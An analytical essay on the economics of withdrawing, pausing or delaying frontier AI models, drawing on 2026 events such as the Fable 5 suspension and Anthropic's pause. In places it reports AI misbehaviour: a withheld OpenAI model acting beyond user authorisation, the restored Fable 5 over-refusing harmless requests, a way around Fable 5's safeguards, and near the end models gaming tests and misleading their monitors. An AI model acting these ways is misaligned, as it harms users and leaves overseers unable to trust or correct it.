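Economists measure investors' reactions to recalls with event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman (1985) used this method to study drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They found that shareholders lost much more than the direct costs of recall, such as destroying or repairing the products, and that competitors' shareholders also lost money.

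Later research did not consistently support the finding for cars. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly (1988) re-examined the same recalls, corrected problems in the data and found little evidence of a significant loss. Brad Barber and Masako Darrough (1996) did find losses when they studied recalls by American and Japanese carmakers from 1973 to 1992. Because researchers disagree about whether the effect exists, it would be unwise to apply a percentage from this research to AI.

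Even a large fall in a share price may have little to do with reputation, because investors also expect lawsuits, lost sales of the recalled product and tighter rules. David Dranove and Chris Olsen (1994) studied announcements about dangerous drugs and attributed shareholders' losses mainly to the regulation investors expected to follow. Expected regulation could also explain why competitors lose money when they have recalled nothing.

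Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) studied American recalls of consumer products between 1996 and 2007 and found that companies that managed a recall proactively lost more value than those that responded passively. The signalling argument might suggest the opposite, that investors reward companies for acting early. The researchers think investors read swift action as a sign that the problem was serious. This resembles the first row of the table, in which the bad news about the product outweighs the good news about the company.

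American companies usually recall consumer products without a formal order, even when they act slowly, so a voluntary recall is not necessarily a proactive one. Investors may also judge a recall differently from customers, who care less about the next quarter's profits. A car owner gets the car back after the repair, but a customer whose AI model is withdrawn may switch to a rival the same day.

### What Anthropic told investors

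In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic lists reputational harm among the possible results if its models outpace its safety measures. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company adds that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation.

Rivals may share some of the reputational benefit when a developer withdraws a dangerous model in time. A developer that considers only its own reputation would then withdraw less readily than the industry as a whole would like. But a withdrawal could also harm rivals' reputations by persuading the public that every company's models are dangerous.

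The prospectus is more specific about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand additional protection in their contracts. A company can therefore lose business by acting on principle, even if nobody finds a fault in its product.

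These warnings concern incidents and disputes, and they don't quantify how a voluntary withdrawal would affect Anthropic's reputation. They also come from a prospectus, which is written for investors, and thezvi reads it as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A developer may want shareholders to expect much smaller sacrifices than it wants customers and regulators to expect.

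### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its November pause, closing at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company said no incident had prompted the decision. Investors who believed this would have had little reason to suspect a hidden fault and some reason to think the company was careful. The rise fits the signalling argument if reputational gains outweighed the cost of delay, but several other events could explain it.

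The index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen about 11% on the previous Friday and was up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. But joining an index does not guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

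Investors were also reacting to reports that Anthropic had found a weakness in some encryption methods, and to speculation that its November revenue had beaten expectations. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists both and gives an opening price of $96.71, about 5% above Friday's close. The price rose another 10% during the day. Investors usually react quickly to a public announcement, so the later rise may be due more to other news or to the index funds.

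Other technology shares also rose. The Nasdaq index gained 1.45%, Alphabet 7.4% and several cybersecurity companies between 8% and 12%, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Anthropic's gain exceeded the Nasdaq's by more than 14 percentage points, but this comparison is not a proper event study, which needs enough price history to establish how a share normally moves with the market. Anthropic had been listed only since 19 November, and its price had already ranged from an opening $111.50, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, to a low of $73.85.

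Part of the November announcement was also already public. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus in October that it had recently chosen to delay the start of training on a new model for more than a month, as Tech Trenches points out. For investors who had read the prospectus, the announcement would have added only further details and Anthropic's proposals for regulation. Some may have bought because they expected the company to fare better with regulators.

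As of early December 2026, no published analysis appears to separate the effect of the pause from these other causes. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell which cause was decisive. The price suggests that investors did not regard a delay of about six weeks as a disaster. It provides no direct evidence about withdrawal, because Anthropic's customers kept every model they were already using.

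## What withdrawal costs customers and breaks in contracts

The withdrawal cost, K, consists of damage to reputation and the cost of refunds, legal claims and lost customers. The customer-related part of K can be far smaller than the customers' own losses.

### How customers come to depend on a model

Suppose an insurer uses a model to read accident reports and approve simple claims. In the first week clerks check every answer, so the insurer could drop the model without much trouble. Over the following months its programmers adjust the model's instructions until it stops misreading handwritten dates, and they write software that relies on the format of its answers. The clerks learn which answers to distrust, but another model would make different mistakes, even though it might be just as accurate on average.

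Approvals also tie a customer to one model. After Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to check before switching whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules required a new review of the replacement. A hospital could need weeks for this review even if its engineers can change the model in an afternoon.

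Some customers don't know which model they depend on. A shop may buy sales software from a company that gets its model through a cloud platform. If the model's developer withdraws it, the developer can notify the cloud platform but may not know that the shop exists. Greenberg Traurig also warned that some software adopts the newest model automatically, and advised companies to check the routing rules that decide where each request goes.

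People also become attached to a model's manner. Someone who has written half a novel with a chatbot may find a more capable replacement worse because it jokes less or gives shorter answers.

All these ties grow stronger with time, so a danger that appears long after release is the hardest on customers.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose that when the developer withdraws the model, the insurer spends 20 on adapting and testing a replacement and loses 10 through delayed claims, a total loss of 30. The developer refunds 2 that the insurer had paid in advance, and the contract rules out any claim for the rest. The insurer also has a one in four chance of taking its business elsewhere, which would cost the developer 8 in future profit. The insurer therefore adds 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4 to K and bears the other 28 of its loss itself.

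A low K makes a developer more willing to withdraw a dangerous model, which protects the people it would harm. But a developer that ignores its customers' losses may also withdraw a useful model over a minor fault, while one that ignores harm to outsiders (a low λ) leaves a dangerous model available. These two errors can offset each other, but only by luck, because customers' losses have no fixed relation to the harm a model does.

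### What the standard contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its API. OpenAI's equivalent is its Services Agreement. The table uses the May 2025 edition, but OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension required by law | Allowed | Allowed |
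| Suspension for safety | Allowed if there is a "risk to" the services | Allowed if a customer's use could cause harm |
| Advance notice of suspension | Not required | Reasonable efforts, unless OpenAI must act at once |
| Guaranteed uptime | None | None |
| Customer's lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| Limit on other damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with similar exceptions |

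Both sets of terms let customers use the company's services but don't guarantee any particular model. Large customers may negotiate better terms. For instance, a signed OpenAI order form overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict.

A withdrawal that the law requires would not breach either contract. It is less clear whether a voluntary safety withdrawal would. Anthropic may suspend any part of its services if it reasonably believes there is a risk to them. A model that helps burglars plan break-ins endangers householders, but it does not obviously put Anthropic's services at risk. Anthropic could reply that serious misuse threatens the services too, for example by leading to lawsuits.

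Even a customer that won this argument would gain little. Anthropic offers its services "as available" and does not promise uninterrupted service. The terms also exclude compensation for lost business and for buying a substitute. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a customer's whole agreement for convenience, but this requirement does not mention removing a single model.

OpenAI may suspend a customer's access to prevent a "Security Emergency", defined to include use by the customer or its users that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. That definition could cover a customer that has done nothing wrong but is using an OpenAI model that has started giving dangerous advice. But under the same clause, OpenAI restores access once the customer has resolved the problem. A customer cannot repair OpenAI's model, which suggests that the clause was written with misbehaving customers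 in mind.

OpenAI could instead rely on its right to update its services. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI has to notify customers, who then have five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the agreement still gave customers this right to leave in August 2026. Leaving might be expensive for a customer that had promised to spend a minimum amount, because any unpaid part of that minimum falls due when the agreement ends, unless the customer ends it "for cause". The May 2025 edition of the agreement does not make clear whether losing a model would count as cause.

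OpenAI also warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could argue that OpenAI breaks this warranty if it suddenly withdraws a model listed in the documentation. That gives OpenAI's customers a somewhat better claim than Anthropic's customers have, though the limits on damages still apply.

Customers who get a model through a cloud company depend on that company's contract. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to Claude through its Bedrock platform. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* commits AWS to reasonable efforts to keep Bedrock running for a certain percentage of each month in each region. If AWS falls short, customers get a credit worth a percentage of that month's Bedrock charges in the region. The commitment covers Bedrock, so the loss of one of its many models might not count as downtime. Even if it did,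 a 25% credit on $10,000 of monthly charges, for instance, would be only $2,500, however much business the customer had lost.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Service tier* announcement (2025) gives customers who reserve capacity a more specific target of 99.5% uptime for model responses, at first for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, so a one-day suspension would miss the target. Customers commit to one or three months at a fixed price, and they would need to know whether payments stop if the model is withdrawn. They would have little recourse to Anthropic, because its *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for cloud platforms.

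Under these standard contracts, a safety withdrawal would probably lead to few successful claims. Most of the non-reputational part of K would then come from customers leaving, which they can do even if the developer has broken no promise.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to end access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It also applied to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners. The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

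The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. According to the law firm Steptoe, American law treats giving such technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign national who used the models. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

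According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. If an American hospital had built Fable 5 into its records system, for example, Anthropic would know the hospital's name and billing address, but not that a Canadian nurse was typing the question. An automated program might also send requests on behalf of many employees at once.

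The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to reduce this danger, because an attacker could use another model. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but security leaders organised by Alex Stamos, formerly of Facebook, also urged the government to lift the order. Others supported the order, including Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, who Steptoe reports agreed with the Republican administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

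Customers lost Fable 5 for almost 19 days, and those who used it through cloud companies waited somewhat longer. Companies that had built it into their products had to find and redirect every connection. Partners who were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software lost a stronger tool. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, argues that taking such models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but partners abroad had to keep waiting.

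The order came early, which limited the damage. Few customers had probably rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which many had presumably been using the week before. If the order had come a year later, more companies would have had no earlier setup ready to go back to.

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

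The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. But the restored product was slightly different. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. A company that had tested the model on 10 June would have had reason to retest it in July.

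Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would measure how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack become possible, how easily someone could turn the method into an attack and how easily others could find it. If governments adopted such a scale, customers could better predict which discoveries might make them lose access to a model.

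### What the suspension did to Anthropic's finances

The most detailed public estimate comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares its forecasts from before the order with those it made six days afterwards:

| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
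| Chance of selling shares to the public before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Market value 90 days after listing, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch attributes the rise in the middle estimate to SpaceX's successful share sale, not to the order. It left its revenue forecast unchanged mainly because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming product, ran on models that the order did not affect. The order made very bad outcomes more likely, since a long dispute could have delayed the sale of shares. After the government lifted the order, the low estimate recovered roughly three-quarters of its fall, to about $720 billion.

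These figures are one forecaster's expectations and do not measure lost sales. As of early December 2026, no public figure appears to show how much revenue Anthropic lost or how many customers left. Analyst David Linthicum suggested to Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries, but added that Europe has no real alternative. If he is right, many European customers stayed because they had no better supplier.

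None of this is strong evidence of what a voluntary withdrawal would cost, because Anthropic could tell customers that it had no choice. Its terms allow it to suspend a service without liability if it reasonably believes the law prohibits providing it, which clearly covers suspending foreign users. A customer with only American staff might have objected that the order did not apply to it, but Anthropic had good reason to be cautious because it could not verify who was using the model. In a voluntary withdrawal, Anthropic would have had to rely on the vaguer "risk to" wording.

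A voluntary withdrawal could also do less damage. The developer could choose the date, warn hospitals first and keep the model running for vetted customers. In June the government set the timing and the conditions of return, and part of the lasting worry was that it might intervene again. That worry could drive customers away from American models in general, whereas a developer's own decision would mostly affect trust in that developer.

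### GPT-4o and its users

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. It did this for product reasons, so the removal was closer to a retirement without notice than to a safety withdrawal. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users protested. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. A fault in the system that chose how much effort GPT-5 put into each answer also made the new model look worse at first, which probably added to the anger.

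Within about a day of GPT-4o's removal, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so. He later said that suddenly removing models people depended on was a mistake. These users had little legal leverage, since individuals use ChatGPT under OpenAI's consumer terms rather than its business agreement. The prospect of cancelled subscriptions and bad publicity probably influenced OpenAI more than its contractual obligations did.

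On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The extra six months had let most people switch on their own, although 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

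If a chatbot harms people by encouraging them to rely on it too much, the users most attached to it may also be those it harms most. In that case, their protests are poor evidence that the developer should bring the model back. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it had kept the model, and a developer that keeps a dangerous model ready for use will face the same pressure from users to restore it.

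### Making withdrawal cheaper

A fallback model lets the developer keep some of its profit after a withdrawal. If it keeps a share *f* of the profit and does no harm itself, the rule for withdrawing becomes:

K < πλrH − (1 − f)B

In the earlier example a harmful model earns B = 100 and does H = 600 of harm. With a fallback that keeps 70% of the profit, the developer gives up only 30. When it is certain that the model is harmful (π = 1), the highest withdrawal cost it should accept rises by 70 in each case:

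| Case | No fallback | Fallback keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm | 500 | 570 |
| Developer bears a quarter of the harm | 50 | 120 |
| Developer bears a quarter, and withdrawal prevents half | −25 | 45 |

The fallback matters most in the last row, where it makes withdrawal worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise refuse it even at K = 0. A fallback probably also reduces K, because customers who still have a usable product are less likely to leave.

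The fallback has to be safer than the model it replaces. If it did a tenth as much harm, a developer that bears all the harm would have a threshold of 0.9 × 600 − 30 = 510. If it did more than about 12% as much harm, that developer would do better to offer no fallback. A developer that bears only a quarter of the harm would still benefit from offering a fallback that did up to 47% as much harm as the original model, so its willingness to offer one doesn't prove that the fallback is safe.

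GPT-4o's users show that the profit a fallback model preserves depends on whether customers have already tried it, as well as on its test scores. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page advises customers to test their software on newer models well before an old one retires, and acknowledges that people who value a particular model lose out. A safety withdrawal leaves no time for such testing, so a careful customer would test a replacement before any problem arose.

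Withdrawing a model is cheaper during a small early stage because fewer customers depend on it and the developer promises them less in their contracts. Anthropic limits its liability for trial versions to $1,000 per customer or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is lower, so withdrawing a trial from 50 partners could cost it at most $50,000 in damages. It can also end its trusted-access programmes without notice if their terms allow it. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, which include anything it labels "alpha", "preview" or "early access".

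These terms suit a trial that lasts a few weeks. But a developer could keep the "preview" label for two years while thousands of businesses came to rely on the model. If the developer then withdrew it, those customers would lose as much as if they had bought a finished product, even though the developer's own K would stay low. Rules on how long a developer may use such labels would prevent this.

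Advance notice helps customers prepare, but it keeps the dangerous model available and gives attackers time to save what they need. Suppose a developer that bears all the harm gives notice lasting a sixth of a period. The model causes another 100 of harm during that time and earns about 17, so the delay makes the outcome about 83 worse. Notice is worthwhile only if it reduces K by more than that. Thirty days' notice may be sensible for a model with a mild fault, but if the model helps people make weapons, the developer should withdraw it at once and help customers afterwards.

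Customers don't all need the same notice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks in advance with safety-critical customers. Developers can do this only if they know who those customers are, which is a reason for cloud companies and resellers to tell them.

A clearer suspension clause would also help both sides. It could let the developer withdraw a model that endangers other people, with fixed payments ending the same day and any advance payments refunded. Refunds would raise K slightly. But customers might accept the clause more readily if they knew they would not have to pay for a withdrawn model, and the developer would no longer have to argue about what counts as a risk to its services.

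### How buyers can prepare

Customers can also reduce their losses by choosing when and how to commit to a model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies option reasoning to a company deciding whether to build AI into its work. The argument is theoretical, and Tewari works at a venture capital firm.

The company can deploy a system now, run a pilot or wait. Deploying earns money at once but has a cost, I, that the company can't recover. A pilot costs less and earns nothing, but it teaches staff how to use AI well. After piloting or waiting, the company sees how good the next models are and deploys only if doing so is profitable.

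A company's benefit in each period is its skill, k, multiplied by the quality, m, of the models it can use. A company that deploys now captures only a share, ρ, of later improvements, because its system is built around today's model. A high ρ means the company can easily switch models.

Here is an illustration with numbers that do not come from Tewari. Today's models have a quality of 10, and next year's will be either 10 or 30, with equal probability. The company's skill is 1, and deployment costs 15. A pilot costs 3 and raises skill to 1.5. The values are then:

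| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, hard to switch (ρ = 0.2) | 10 − 15 + 12 | 7 |
| Wait | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (30 − 15) | 7.5 |
| Pilot | −3 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (45 − 15) | 12 |
| Deploy now, easy to switch (ρ = 0.8) | 10 − 15 + 18 | 13 |

The pilot is better than waiting because the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Deploying now is best only if the company can capture more than 70% of future improvements.

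Faster progress can be a reason to delay. If next year's models have a quality of 15 or 35 instead, the easily switched system is worth 17, but the pilot is worth 19.5 and becomes the best choice. The company that runs a pilot gets the full improvement and can use it with more skilled staff. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox, because better future models make AI more valuable but can make deploying it today less attractive. Greater uncertainty about future models also raises the value of waiting and of a pilot, since both let the company decline the new models if they are worse than hoped. It does not change the value of deploying now.

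The model covers AI models that improve, but it is easy to extend to ones that are withdrawn. If there is a 20% chance that the developer withdraws the installed model before the second year, a company that can't switch risks losing its second-year benefit of 12, and the value of deploying falls from 7 to 4.6. A company that can move to an equally good model at no expense still gets 13. The chance of withdrawal is therefore another reason to build systems that work with several models, in line with Steptoe's advice not to let anything critical depend on a single one.

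Customers who can switch easily can claim less from the developer after a withdrawal and have less reason to protest, but they are more likely to leave.

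## Testing the two accounts on decisions of 2025 and 2026

Option value and competition can each explain why a developer holds a model back or rushes its release. Comparing the two explanations requires cases where they predict different decisions and where no other factor is likely to have determined the decision.

### What each account predicts

If option value guides developers, they should delay more when they are very unsure whether a model is harmful, when they can learn quickly and when withdrawal is costly. Suppose a company suspects that its new model ignores users' spending limits, and a month of tests would settle the question. It should wait for the results, especially if thousands of customers would have to rebuild their software after a withdrawal. If the tests would take three years, waiting makes much less sense.

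If developers are in a race, we would expect them to release sooner as their rivals catch up, because delay would then lose them customers. We would expect them to delay only if they have a lead, their rivals have committed to delay too, or they have a cheap substitute to sell in the meantime.

| Event | Option value predicts | Race models predict |
|---|---|---|
| A rival draws level | Little change | Earlier release |
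| More testing could settle a serious doubt | Delay | Delay only with a lead, a shared commitment or a substitute |
| Withdrawal becomes more expensive | Longer delay or a smaller first stage | No direct effect |
| Tests clear the model | Release, whatever rivals do | Release |

The two accounts differ most in what they predict will end a delay. A developer guided by option value should release the model when the tests go well, even if no rival has launched, and keep waiting if they go badly, even if one has. A developer in a race should hurry when a rival launches.

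### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety standards in internal tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model did not stay within what users had authorised. For instance, someone might ask such a model to look for a cheaper phone contract and find that it has already cancelled the old one. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

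Customers still had new OpenAI models to use. GPT-6 Astra had come out on 3 September, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on the news blog Freedom Bunker.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the September decision. Exame (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came out the same day and that both models were meant for professional work and for building into other products. On 18 November, OpenAI published a document that described the September decision as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

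Option value explains this sequence well. OpenAI found the fault through its own testing, so it did not need customers to discover it. A seven-week wait is also a small burden compared with removing a disobedient model from thousands of businesses. But the sequence alone does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests its predecessor had failed.

Race models can account for OpenAI's delay, though it seems to count against them because it came just after a rival had moved ahead. Before GPT-6.2 came out, thezvi judged Opus 5.5 to be clearly the best model available. Race models predict that a developer that has just lost its lead will hurry, but they allow for delay when it has other recent models to sell, and OpenAI had two. The release date also fits a race, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and one day before Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

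A company that cared only about its profits could have made the same decision, which is a simpler explanation than either account. A model that acts without permission harms the customer who pays for it, so businesses might refuse to buy it. A model that helped burglars choose houses would be a better test, because it would satisfy the buyer and harm other people.

To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how often each model exceeded its authority and what rate OpenAI had decided beforehand to accept. Evidence ended the delay if GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that OpenAI had set in September, whereas competition ended it if OpenAI relaxed the standard in November as its rivals launched new models.

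### What Anthropic paused

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed rules on 30 November for all frontier developers and described what Anthropic had already done on its own. Many news reports conflated these measures. For example, the headline of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) does not make clear that the six weeks concern a training run, though the article quotes Amodei's description of a separate pause on releases.

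| Measure | Reason given | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse are not good enough for more capable models | Better classifiers, with no date |
| Limited use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | Testing was unfinished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | No published test or date |
| Pretraining of the next model moved from November to January | The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |
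| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | People need time to study a model before it helps build the next one | Two weeks after training, for each model |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had led to the delay. The company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

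The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic calls it an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the wait, staff may use the model for safety research but not for research that would make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could serve both safety and capability.

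Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's own shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals, but reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, Nolan reports. These moves are indefinite. By contrast, the company reassigned about 150 product engineers to security and related work in April, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning, according to Axios.

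### How much the pause gives up

Race models would be in more trouble if the pause was expensive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees about the effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far each measure would push back two future events: AI systems taking over all AI research, and AI systems becoming able to do nearly all office work. His median estimates are:

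| Measure | All AI research | Nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait for everyone | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

He estimates that the delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can still improve existing models, test new methods and prepare a better training run during the six weeks. His model's forecasts have wide uncertainty, so the exact number of days matters less than the large difference between the measures.

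Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. Delaying one model by six weeks might lose Anthropic important customers in the summer the model was due, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The pause on general release has a more immediate cost, but Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before announcing the pause. Like OpenAI in September, it had a new product to sell while it held back the next one. The total cost depends mainly on how long the pause lasts.

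### Which account explains Anthropic's pause?

Option value explains the attention to security. Anthropic could not recall stolen weights, so it should secure its computers before it trains a model that powerful thieves would want.

But much of the delay is for preparation rather than learning, and that part adds no option value. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, and most of that work would have been worthwhile whatever it later learned about the next model.

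The 14-day wait is closer to the theory because it gives people time to learn about a model before that model influences the next one. The wait would have more option value if Anthropic specified which findings would extend it.

Race models predict that a developer without a clear lead will not pause alone, and Anthropic's lead was doubtful. OpenAI and Google had both released flagship models since Fable 5.2. Freedom Bunker reports that Google says Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on an index of programming agents. Anthropic's pause is therefore evidence against the simplest race models, though weaker evidence if the company's unreleased models gave it a lead that outsiders could not see.

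Amodei also hopes that restraint will spread, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices. If he is right, a developer that acts alone can change what its rivals do next. The earlier payoff table excluded this possibility because each developer chose once and had no influence on the other.

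In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is at the same time racing towards superintelligence and drawing its rivals along. He also doubts the evidence from recruits, since people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices.

### Acting alone after the prospectus

Anthropic based its February 2026 policy on the logic of a race. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. After reading the October prospectus closely, thezvi concluded that pacing the frontier "is not something they will do on their own". About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had paused releases and delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

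One interpretation is that Anthropic is more willing to make real sacrifices for safety than it told investors. The same close reading supports this, because it found that the prospectus played down that willingness.

Another reading is that Anthropic never ruled out such measures. The prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, so the company may have meant only that it would not slow its whole programme unilaterally. Freedom Bunker reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, had told CNBC that "we called for pacing, not pausing".

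A more hostile reading is that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third, Roger Dearnaley, notes that the staff transfers are a further expense, and sees no contradiction in asking everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone.

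The second reading fits the training delay best, since the prospectus mentioned the delay. It is less convincing for the pause on general release, which affects products that Anthropic could otherwise sell. The hostile reading cannot explain why Anthropic would move more than 100 people away from building models, unless the company greatly exaggerated the transfers.

### Models that may never come out

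Six days before Anthropic's announcement, Mills (2026) reported the views of more than two dozen unnamed sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some employees of the two companies doubt that certain models can ever be released. Others think researchers can fix the problems, and some want the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

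The sources gave two main reasons for concern. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to exploit the tests and get around restrictions. The most advanced models also increasingly conceal their reasoning, and some produce misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

Outsiders cannot judge how representative these sources are, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The companies confirmed much less. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company announced that it would keep a whole generation of models private.

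If the sources are right about concealment, delay has less option value than it seems. Without a way to detect deception, a developer might test a deceptive model for another year and become more confident without being better informed.

A developer can also benefit from a model it never sells. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. Exame reports that two groups specialising in computer-checked mathematics said they had verified it. A model that can do such work may also help its developer build the next model.

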